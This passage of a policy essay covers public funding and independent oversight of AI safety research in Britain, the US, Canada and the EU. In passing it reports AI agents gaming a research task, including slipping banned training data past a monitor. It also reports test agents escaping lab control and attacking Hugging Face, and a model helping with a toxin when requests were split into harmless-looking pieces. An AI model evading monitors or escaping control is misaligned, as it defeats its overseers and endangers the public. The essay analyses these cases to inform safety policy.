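A government also has to decide which technologies to speed up. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, a country might try to have better vaccines and disease monitoring ready before AI can help an amateur make a new virus. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a similar idea in 2023 as "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration.

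Britain has begun to spend substantial public money on such work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. The funding for biological defence includes £100 million for a new laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's total backing at up to £300 million, including up to £200 million in free use of models that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised.

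Protective technology, such as a vaccine or a repaired power grid, has a big advantage over research on AI models because it protects people whether or not any AI company cooperates.

One objection to funding defensive technologies is that nobody can reliably separate them from offensive ones. A program that finds software flaws for a hospital will also find them for a blackmailer, who needs only one that the hospital hasn't fixed. Another objection is that defences may create false confidence, leading governments to tolerate a faster AI race. Defences against human criminals may also be of little use against an AI system that is cleverer than the people who designed those defences.

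Supporters can reply that the sorting need not be perfect. Testing waste water for new diseases, for example, is of almost no use to a terrorist. The idea works well for products like this that have one obvious use, but much less well for general research on how to make AI do what people want.

### Five ways to spend the money

Governments can pay for research in several ways, each of which requires them to know something different at the start.

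| Instrument | What the funder must know in advance | Best use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grants | Which applicants have promising ideas | Early work with no agreed goal |
| Prizes | How to recognise success | Narrow problems with a test that is hard to cheat |
| State research institute | Which broad problems will matter for years, and whom to hire | Testing unreleased models |
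| Advance purchase | What the product must do, how many to buy and at what price | Vaccines, sensors, secure hardware |
| Free computing power | That researchers lack computing power more than ideas, staff or access | Large experiments at universities |

McGinnis preferred grants to prizes because nobody could define what a winner would have to achieve. A prize for a narrower goal can also fail. If a government offered £10 million for the model that gave the fewest deceptive answers on a published test, entrants would train their models to pass that test, and some of those models would still give deceptive answers elsewhere.

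In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. They could write the contract because doctors already knew what such a vaccine had to do. A health ministry could write a similar contract for a machine that detects dangerous DNA orders, but nobody could write one for an AI system that never tries to escape human control.

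A state institute does not have to name a product or a winning idea. It can change direction quickly, keep secrets and build up staff who understand the newest models. Companies are more willing to show an unreleased model to a few vetted officials than to hundreds of grant holders. However, a minister can also quickly redirect an institute badly, and a university with a three-year grant is harder to pressure.

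Free computing power seems the simplest option. It helps when researchers lack money for chips, but not when they need to see how a company trained its model. Funders often combine several kinds of support. Britain's Alignment Project offers grants, up to £5 million of cloud computing and introductions to private investors.

### The British programmes

Britain probably spends more public money on frontier AI safety than any other country. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million, and the Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026. The institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

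Publicly funded safety research has so far produced mainly measurements. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government needs this figure to estimate how long hospitals have to prepare before open-weight models catch up, and companies have little reason to produce it for the public. The Institute also published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

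The AI Security Institute also gives grants to outsiders. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI. A separate £5 million fund offers grants with the same maximum for work on open questions in AI security.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, is larger. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether anyone could act on the results. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The fund has £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

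The money comes from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, which alone supplied about a fifth of it. This gets companies to pay for a public good, but the people running the fund might avoid projects that embarrass donors they hope will give again.

One recipient is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is designing an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Another grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which studies how rules and incentives might shape the behaviour of AI systems, including what happens if developers make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose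 outcome researchers might be able to predict statistically.

A company with a product to ship might skip long shots like these. They are too recent to have shown much. The fair test will be whether any of them changes how a frontier developer trains its models, which could take years.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds ambitious research, runs Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams, two led from Oxford, would develop the mathematics and apply it where safety is critical. In June 2025 ARIA also sought a single team to lead the machine-learning part, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

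ARIA originally wanted to develop safety standards for AI that could transform the world. Ammann announced a change in the agency's thinking in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's purpose. The current version describes using fleets of AI agents to check critical software and the machinery it controls, because AI now writes software much faster than people can verify it. This goal is worthwhile and easier to test, but it is further from the original worry about how to trust a very powerful AI system. Still, a funder that never changed its plans would be worse. ARIA also warns applicants to its open call that it may make no awards in a given round, a discipline that many grant programmes lack.

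### American, Canadian and European programmes

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, "up to" $10 million of that was for the Center. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists the Center's current budget as $11 million and the 2027 request as $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%.

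In June a House committee approved a bill to give the Center a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The National Science Foundation, which funds American universities, awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning, with help from a private charity. From 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on defending AI against images that attackers have altered to fool it. That work produced free software for testing defences, though the programme was designed with military systems in mind and began before chatbots were common.

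The future of American science funding is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* describes a proposal to give the science agencies $22.8 billion in 2027, 31.3% less than in 2026. In July, Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that lawmakers had questioned the president's science adviser about the cuts. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that Congress had still not settled the figures in November and that temporary funding runs out on 11 December. The government is meanwhile spending about $5 billion on using AI for science, but it has lost interest in funding much of the research on AI safety.

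Canada announced an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs the institute's grants for outside scientists, and both organisations support the Alignment Project. The European Union paid €12 million from 2020 for TAILOR, a network of universities and companies that studied trustworthy AI. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for help in testing general-purpose models under the AI Act. Unlike most grants, this funding links research to enforcement, because it pays for tools a regulator needs.

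### How small the sums are

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.6 million an hour. The next table shows how long each public budget would last at that rate, assuming $1.35 to the pound and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

| Programme | Budget | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | $11 million | 4 hours |
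| National Science Foundation awards, 2023 | $10.9 million | 4 hours |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 14 hours |
| Canadian institute, five years | C$50 million | 14 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 31 hours |
| AI Security Institute, additional money | £120 million | 63 hours |

Together these programmes would pay Anthropic's computing bill for less than six days, although several of them have to last for years. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because Anthropic uses most of its computers to serve customers and train products. Comparing public and private spending on safety would be better, but companies do not publish comparable figures. Private spending on safety must be far below the total for computing, but may still be well above what governments spend.

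Governments seem to be far from the fifth block in the earlier example. A serious accident could harm so many people that a few hundred million dollars would be too much only if safety research were nearly worthless. A larger budget could still do little good if the people handing it out chose badly.

### Can anyone pick good proposals?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) produced some of the best evidence on this in *TASTE*. They used an AI model to write safety research proposals. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

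Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgments they felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues also excluded pairs with close scores. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal the first time.

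This is discouraging for grant panels. Real panels do have some advantages, since applicants differ in skill and record, and 800 real applications would probably vary more than the AI-written proposals did. But a panel cannot drop the close cases, which are the ones near the line between acceptance and rejection. Agreement is also a weak standard, since experts can agree and be wrong. Nobody has yet checked which of these proposals would have succeeded.

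The study suggests cheap improvements. Reviewers should talk to one another before deciding and record how sure they are. When proposals are too close to call, a funder could draw lots, as the British Academy does for some small grants. It could also accept that most projects will fail and spread its money widely, since one important success can make up for many failures.

AI is not yet ready to replace the panel. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of them. Almost all the other models scored so close to 50% that they might have been guessing. These included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the small differences between models mean little.

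AI may also make the panel's job harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that human researchers later published in four areas of computing. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Panels used to treat a clear, well-organised application as a sign of a careful researcher. Anyone can now use AI to produce hundreds of such applications in an afternoon, and the panel has to work out which contain good ideas.

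### Automated researchers

AI is much better at safety research when a computer can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel:

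1. They read a summary of earlier research and the results so far.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for cheating.
4. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program tested the trained model for the fault, and also checked that it had not become noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
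6. The agents compared results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not help.

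The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding chips, while one researcher's eight-hour day would cost $1,200.

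In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The test covered only the ten faults, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves as a whole.

If these results hold up, governments should change which safety research they fund. Paying people to invent fixes for well-measured faults will make less sense, since the agents do it cheaply and companies can pay for that work themselves. However, the agents can only work on faults that someone has learned to measure. They also needed several different tests for each fault, because methods developed against only one did not work more generally. Good tests are a public good, and companies have the least reason to create the ones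 their own products would fail. A state institute could build these tests and keep some secret, so that developers could not train for them.

Public money would still have to pay for people to judge work on problems that have no test. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran a method hoping for a better score by chance, but in some it tried to slip banned training data past the monitor. People could catch this because the rules were clear and a program checked the results. If an agent instead produced a theory of how superhuman AI might deceive people, a confident mistake could go unnoticed.

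### Access to models and accidental help for capabilities

Outside researchers usually work on weaker models than the ones that worry them. Only the companies can look inside a frontier model, compare versions from different stages of its training or remove its safeguards. Chen and colleagues could experiment on an early version of Opus 4.8 because two of them had ties to Anthropic. A larger budget would not have given a university team the same access.

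Open-weight models help a good deal because anyone can study their internals, and the best are only months behind the most advanced systems. But they may not show dangers that appear first in those advanced systems, especially if companies stop releasing them. A grant also buys less frontier research than it seems to. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600,000 of AI a year at list prices, so the Alignment Project's usual maximum grant of £1 million would cover one such researcher's AI for a little over two years and leave nothing for a salary. Outside assessors who work inside the companies avoid some of these problems, but the companies have accepted only a few organisations.

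Safety research can also speed up AI development in general. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and this training turned raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. The same could happen with better ways of collecting expert opinions. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one contributor conceded that the method might also help with capabilities, but expected safety researchers to use it more.

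Funders also risk paying for capability research that is labelled as safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests rose along with general ability, so a company could improve its scores just by building a more capable model. To guard against this, a funder can ask whether a project would make AI safer at a given level of ability. Research on detecting deception mostly meets that standard, while research on making agents more reliable often does not. Nobody can separate safety from capability research exactly, and a funder that refused every project with a commercial use would rule out the findings that companies are most likely to adopt.

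### How politics steers the money

Grants give officials less power over AI than ownership does, but politicians still decide what the money is for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Electronic Specifier's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes the new focus on cyberattacks, crime and weapons. Ministers also said the Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was defensible, and the Institute has since put more money into alignment. But researchers who had planned their work around the earlier priorities had no say in it.

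The American case is more worrying. NIST justified the larger budget for its AI centre as a way to speed up innovation and promote "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That is an odd job for a centre that also tests American models for danger, and it recalls the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

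Public research money can give the state some control over AI companies, depending on who spends it. A panel of scientists that funds universities has almost none, but a government laboratory that sees companies' unreleased models and answers to the president has some, and may have more if companies fear its recommendations. A fixed term for the director, a duty to publish and independent reviewers would help, and Congress could include all three in the bill that makes the Center permanent.

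### Who has to use the results?

Publishing a safety method, even an excellent one, does not make anyone use it. Volvo introduced the modern car seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design free of charge, but widespread use in the United States still needed two kinds of law. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after 1984, when states began to require people to wear them.

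AI companies do adopt some findings voluntarily. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group received early access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. One version, with its outer filters switched off, had rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that catch dangerous orders. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request before it released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused, so the change strengthened a second line of defence that few customers would have noticed.

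That repair was presumably cheap. Research can encourage voluntary adoption by making other precautions cheap too, which is the best argument for combining grants with self-regulation. In the earlier example of two companies, a precaution cost 6 and was worth 4 to the company that took it, so both skipped it. If research cut the cost to 3, each company would gain 1 by taking the precaution, whatever the other did. But if a company that skipped it could also take business worth 3 from a rival slowed by the precaution, both would skip it again unless the cost fell below 1. Some research will lower the cost that far, but research showing that companies should wait probably won't.

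The companies that most need a new safety method may also be the last to adopt it. In an invented example, three careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and two careless ones each have a 6% chance. A publicly funded method would halve the risk for any company that used it.

| Companies using the method | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
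| The three careful ones | 13.0% |
| All five | 7.3% |

If only the three careful companies adopt the method, the public gets less than a fifth of the possible benefit. Doubling the research budget might produce a second method, but only the same three companies would adopt it. Getting the other two companies to use the first method would help much more.

Research can give regulators something specific to require. McGinnis was right that officials could not write clear requirements for safe AI, but publicly funded tests could gradually make this possible, as the European Commission evidently hopes its testing contracts will. Governments can also act without a new law. They buy a great deal of AI and could refuse models whose developers ignore well-established methods, provided they publish the standard and apply it to every supplier. The companies that pay into the Alignment Project could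 commit to trying its most promising results on their own frontier models and publishing what happened, including when they decide not to use them.

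## Private development under independent public oversight

A legislature could require careless companies to use safety methods from public research without owning or directing those companies. If that works, state control and self-regulation are not the only options. The position under study depends on this approach failing, because its seventh premise is that a regulator either becomes a controller or comes to serve the industry. Supporters of independent oversight propose four main designs, which expose the regulator to different pressures.

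| Design | Who sets the goal | Who inspects | Who punishes | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | The legislature decides what companies must reveal, but companies largely choose their own safety standards | Anyone who reads the documents, and in Europe a public office | State attorneys general, or the European Commission | Companies make promises too vague to break |
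| Licensed private inspectors | A public body | Competing private firms | The inspectors, and the public body that licenses them | Inspectors go easy on the developers who pay them |
| Liability and ordinary enforcement | General laws against deception and harm, as judges interpret them | Government lawyers with subpoenas, usually after an accident | Courts | Companies lobby for immunity, or officials choose targets for political reasons |
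| Capacity first | Elected politicians, when they see a need | A well-funded public agency | Nobody, until the legislature acts | The agency depends on industry for staff and information, or a president redirects it |

### Disclosure laws

Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information, from reporting rules, which make them give it to a government agency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist mainly of transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework much like the ones they already wrote voluntarily. California also requires them to follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

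The European Union asks for more. A company that follows its Code of Practice for general-purpose models writes a framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and sends some of this material to the European AI Office. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, California's $1 million fine would equal about 23 minutes of computing costs, while 3% of a year's turnover would be about $1.4 billion at its second-quarter rate of sales.

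These laws place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Outsiders also may not learn what a company has left out unless an employee tells them. SB 53's special protections for whistleblowers cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so other employees who discover a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws.

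Legislators also have to decide which models to cover. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model, which is faster than passing a new bill but makes it easier for officials to expand their own authority.

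### Licensed private inspectors

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private firms should do most of the inspecting. They think governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, but that industry has no right to settle questions of value for everyone else. Clark works at Anthropic, which such firms would inspect. Their main example concerns biological weapons:

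1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed inspector.
2. A public expert group sets the goal. Inspectors must be able to give high confidence that even the best known attacks cannot make a model help terrorists produce certain toxins.
3. Inspection firms apply for licences by showing that their methods meet this goal.
4. Each developer chooses an inspector and pays it. The inspector can require changes to the model and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.
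5. The expert group keeps checking the inspectors' results, and can suspend or revoke their licences.

This largely answers McGinnis's objection that officials cannot write clear requirements for safe AI. Officials would have to judge whether an inspector's methods work, which is still hard but does not require them to design a safe model. Hadfield and Clark also expect profit to draw engineers and investors into inspection. An inspection firm could hold licences in several countries, so a developer would not need a separate inspector for each.

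American states have begun to create parts of this system. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary of the 2026 laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. California's governor signed two laws in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One, SB 813, sets up a process for writing standards for verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering an audit.

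These laws are much weaker than Hadfield and Clark's plan. The Transparency Coalition compares the auditors to accountants, who check whether a company has followed the law and its own procedures. A company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model. SB 813 is also voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that another California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside the major companies and extend the state's rules to the development of models.

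### One model and two inspectors

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model under Hadfield and Clark's system and can choose between two licensed inspectors. Inspector A spends two weeks asking the model thousands of standard trick questions. The model refuses almost all of them, so A would pass it. Inspector B gives a team of biologists eight weeks to test the model. They find that it will help make a toxin if they split the work into harmless-looking pieces, so B would fail it.

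| | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2 million | $6 million |
| Sales lost while waiting, at $20 million a week | $40 million | $160 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $42 million | $166 million |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The developer saves $124 million by choosing A, and may sincerely believe that A's test is good enough. There are only five to ten frontier developers in the world, so B may have lost a large part of its income. B cuts its next test to four weeks, and A then cuts its own to one week. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market for inspectors is hard to sustain when there are only two or three developers, and frontier AI doesn't have many more than that.

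Under this plan, inspectors compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because every inspector has to meet the government's goal to keep its licence. This works only if the government can tell when an inspector's pass was a mistake. Credit rating agencies show what happens when it can't. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage investments, the law shielded the agencies from liability for errors, and no public body formally supervised them. The agencies gave excellent ratings to investments that then collapsed.

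The public body could deter A from being lenient by repeating some of its tests. Suppose leniency earns A an extra $3 million per model. If the public body re-tests one approved model in ten and always finds what A missed, leniency doesn't pay as long as A loses more than $30 million each time it is caught. If A's licence is worth only $10 million in future profits, the threat of losing it is too weak. The public body would have to re-test more than three models in ten, or make A put down a forfeitable deposit of more than $20 million. If the re-tests catch only half of what A missed, the public body needs twice as many re-tests or twice the total penalty.

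Re-testing every frontier model would be feasible because there are so few. But the public body would then need testers as good as B's, and Hadfield and Clark proposed private inspectors partly because governments struggle to hire such people. They admit that their plan only reduces this difficulty. The government also has to pay for enough supervision. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after an underfunded regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing.

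A cheaper remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on factories in Gujarat, India, where auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported pollution as just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. This is good evidence for changing who picks and pays the inspector, although pollution is easier to measure than a model's hidden abilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

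How the government pays inspectors also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of competing inspectors, warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave well under careful inspectors, who would then earn nothing. It recommends paying inspectors by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

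In the example, the public body should also make the developer disclose every inspection it has commissioned, so that it cannot fail B's inspection, hide the result and then go to A. B's biologists can show the public body how they got help from the model, and release can wait until the developer has fixed the problem. Cases are harder when A and B agree about what the model does but disagree about how much help is too much. The public body has to decide that for both of them, because it is a question of value.

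Even the best assessors find it difficult to be independent. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI supplied. There is no sign that this softened METR's findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. But an inspector that depends on donations from the company it inspects can do only as much work as that company will fund.

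### Lawsuits and ordinary enforcement

The state can also punish AI companies under general laws that predate the technology. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

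The investigation has already revealed more than voluntary disclosure did. OpenAI had told the public about only 27 incidents in which agents slipped out of its control during tests, but it admitted to more than 80 when the state investigated, the complaint alleges (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Investigators can subpoena documents that a company would never publish. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

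The penalties are hard to predict. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived, and a million deceived users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could be the most important result, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge with no technical staff would have to supervise it.

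The Federal Trade Commission is using similarly broad powers over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Officials could abuse such powers to punish a company that had criticised the president. That motive is less likely here because the Commission is also investigating OpenAI, but a law with a narrower standard would leave less room for suspicion.

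General laws don't require anyone to predict the technology, and the industry cannot easily capture every court and attorney general at once. Boone counted at least eight other states already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. But these cases mostly begin after the damage. California sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit but would have been far too slow if the agents had been attacking hospitals. Lawsuits also cannot adequately deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible. They work best alongside inspections, because a company that hides a danger from its inspector gives a court clear evidence of deception.

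### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments prepare to regulate AI without imposing many rules yet. They think that AI could within ten years transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows which rules it will need, and that competent agencies take years to build. They therefore want governments to collect information, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. If a danger turns out to require strict rules, officials will then know enough to write good ones.

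They would spend almost any amount of public money on this. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition is worth the cost. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure if spending were the only drawback, but they recognise that it is not. For example, they leave out broader emergency powers because a president could use them to punish opponents. Model testing and whistleblower protections give officials much less power to abuse.

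The proposal is a good reply to people who think governments know too little to regulate AI, since it treats ignorance as a problem that money can reduce. It also suits people who disagree about how dangerous AI will be. But Winter and Bullock published it only in April 2026, and an agency that takes years to build may not be ready if AI starts improving itself as soon as some people expect. Even if the agency is ready, the legislature still has to act on its warnings, and as Winter and Bullock point out in another context, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

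Conditional rules, which they also recommend, would reduce this problem. Congress could pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For instance, if a public test showed that a model could do most AI research unaided, its developer might have to admit inspectors and stop using the model for that research until the inspectors were satisfied. Legislators could agree on such a rule even if they disagreed about whether the event would ever happen. However, companies would have a reason to dispute the test or avoid running it, as they do with the thresholds in their own frameworks, so a public body would have to run it.

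### Rules for the government's own use of AI

None of these designs would prevent a government from misusing a model that had passed every inspection. A model that refuses to help terrorists may still help police track peaceful protesters. Rules that apply only to companies would leave this gap, which is most serious for people whose main fear is that the state will seize power.

Winter and Bullock would require governments to use only law-following AI. Public bodies would develop tests of whether a model refuses illegal orders, and a statute would forbid officials to use models that perform badly. The tests would have to include requests that look innocent individually, since nearly every model complied with these in Hall's experiment. Legislators would also have to define which uses are illegal. They would first need to ban AI-driven surveillance of citizens without a warrant, because a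 law-following model will carry out mass surveillance if the law allows it.

Existing rules have large exceptions. The European Union's AI Act restricts how police use facial recognition in public places, but exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but it is department policy, which a defence secretary can change without congressional approval.

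Enforcement is the hardest part, because a president will not reliably punish officials for following the president's own orders. The inspectors should therefore answer to the legislature, as the US Government Accountability Office does, and have the right to see classified systems and their records. Congress could refuse to fund a system that had failed its tests, and judges could throw out evidence that officials had gathered with it. Some of this would have to happen in secret, so members of the opposition party would need access too. A government that broke all these rules at once would be hard to stop, but the rules would make it harder for that government to pass off its actions as normal.

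### Would oversight grow into control?

Winter and Bullock concede that officials who are given a new power may start to see too many problems as reasons to use it. Hadfield and Clark expect a similar danger after an accident, when angry legislators might stop setting goals and start dictating technical details to the inspectors. An official who can delay the release of a product worth $20 million a week can also use that power to bargain for favours that no statute mentions.

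This objection is serious, but regulation does not inevitably become control. The US government has required approval for new medicines since 1938, and it still does not own the drug companies or choose which diseases they study. Officials can also intervene without a licensing law, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

A legislature can make the drift less likely by requiring published criteria and written reasons, confining the regulator to a short list of dangers, and barring it from considering a model's political opinions. It can also borrow the rule for film censors, so that a model's release goes ahead after a deadline unless the regulator persuades a judge to stop it. That rule would weaken the regulator against a real danger if judges were slow or deferred to the company. People will accept that risk only if they fear the government more than AI.

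### Is it too slow or too weak?

Critics who worry most about catastrophe think independent oversight is inadequate. An annual audit may examine a model that the company has already replaced. California plans to certify verifiers by 2028, according to Stan, but the decisive period could be over by then. Many rules apply when a company releases a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. American inspectors also cannot stop Chinese developers.

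Some of these weaknesses come from the particular laws. A legislature could put inspectors inside the companies, as the Assure Act would, and cover models that companies use only internally. It could also let the regulator halt a training run at once and hold the hearing afterwards. But these changes would bring the regulator closer to the control the other critics fear. They would also not help if inspectors could not recognise a dangerous model, a problem a state project would share.

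Governments may refuse to impose strict rules on private AI developers for fear of losing the race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that deregulation gains them very little. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains only a brief advantage. He also argues that rules don't necessarily slow companies down. In a pilot of a voluntary American risk framework, 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work, and financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15% more money.

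Those figures come from voluntary or supportive schemes, so they are weak evidence of the effects of a regulator that can stop a release for two months. A small gap is also a reason to avoid delays, because a country that is only slightly ahead can lose its lead during a short one. Abiri's argument is strongest for rules that delay developers by only days, such as requirements to report accidents and protect models from theft. A government that wants to impose long pauses will probably need an agreement with its rivals as well as a regulator at home.
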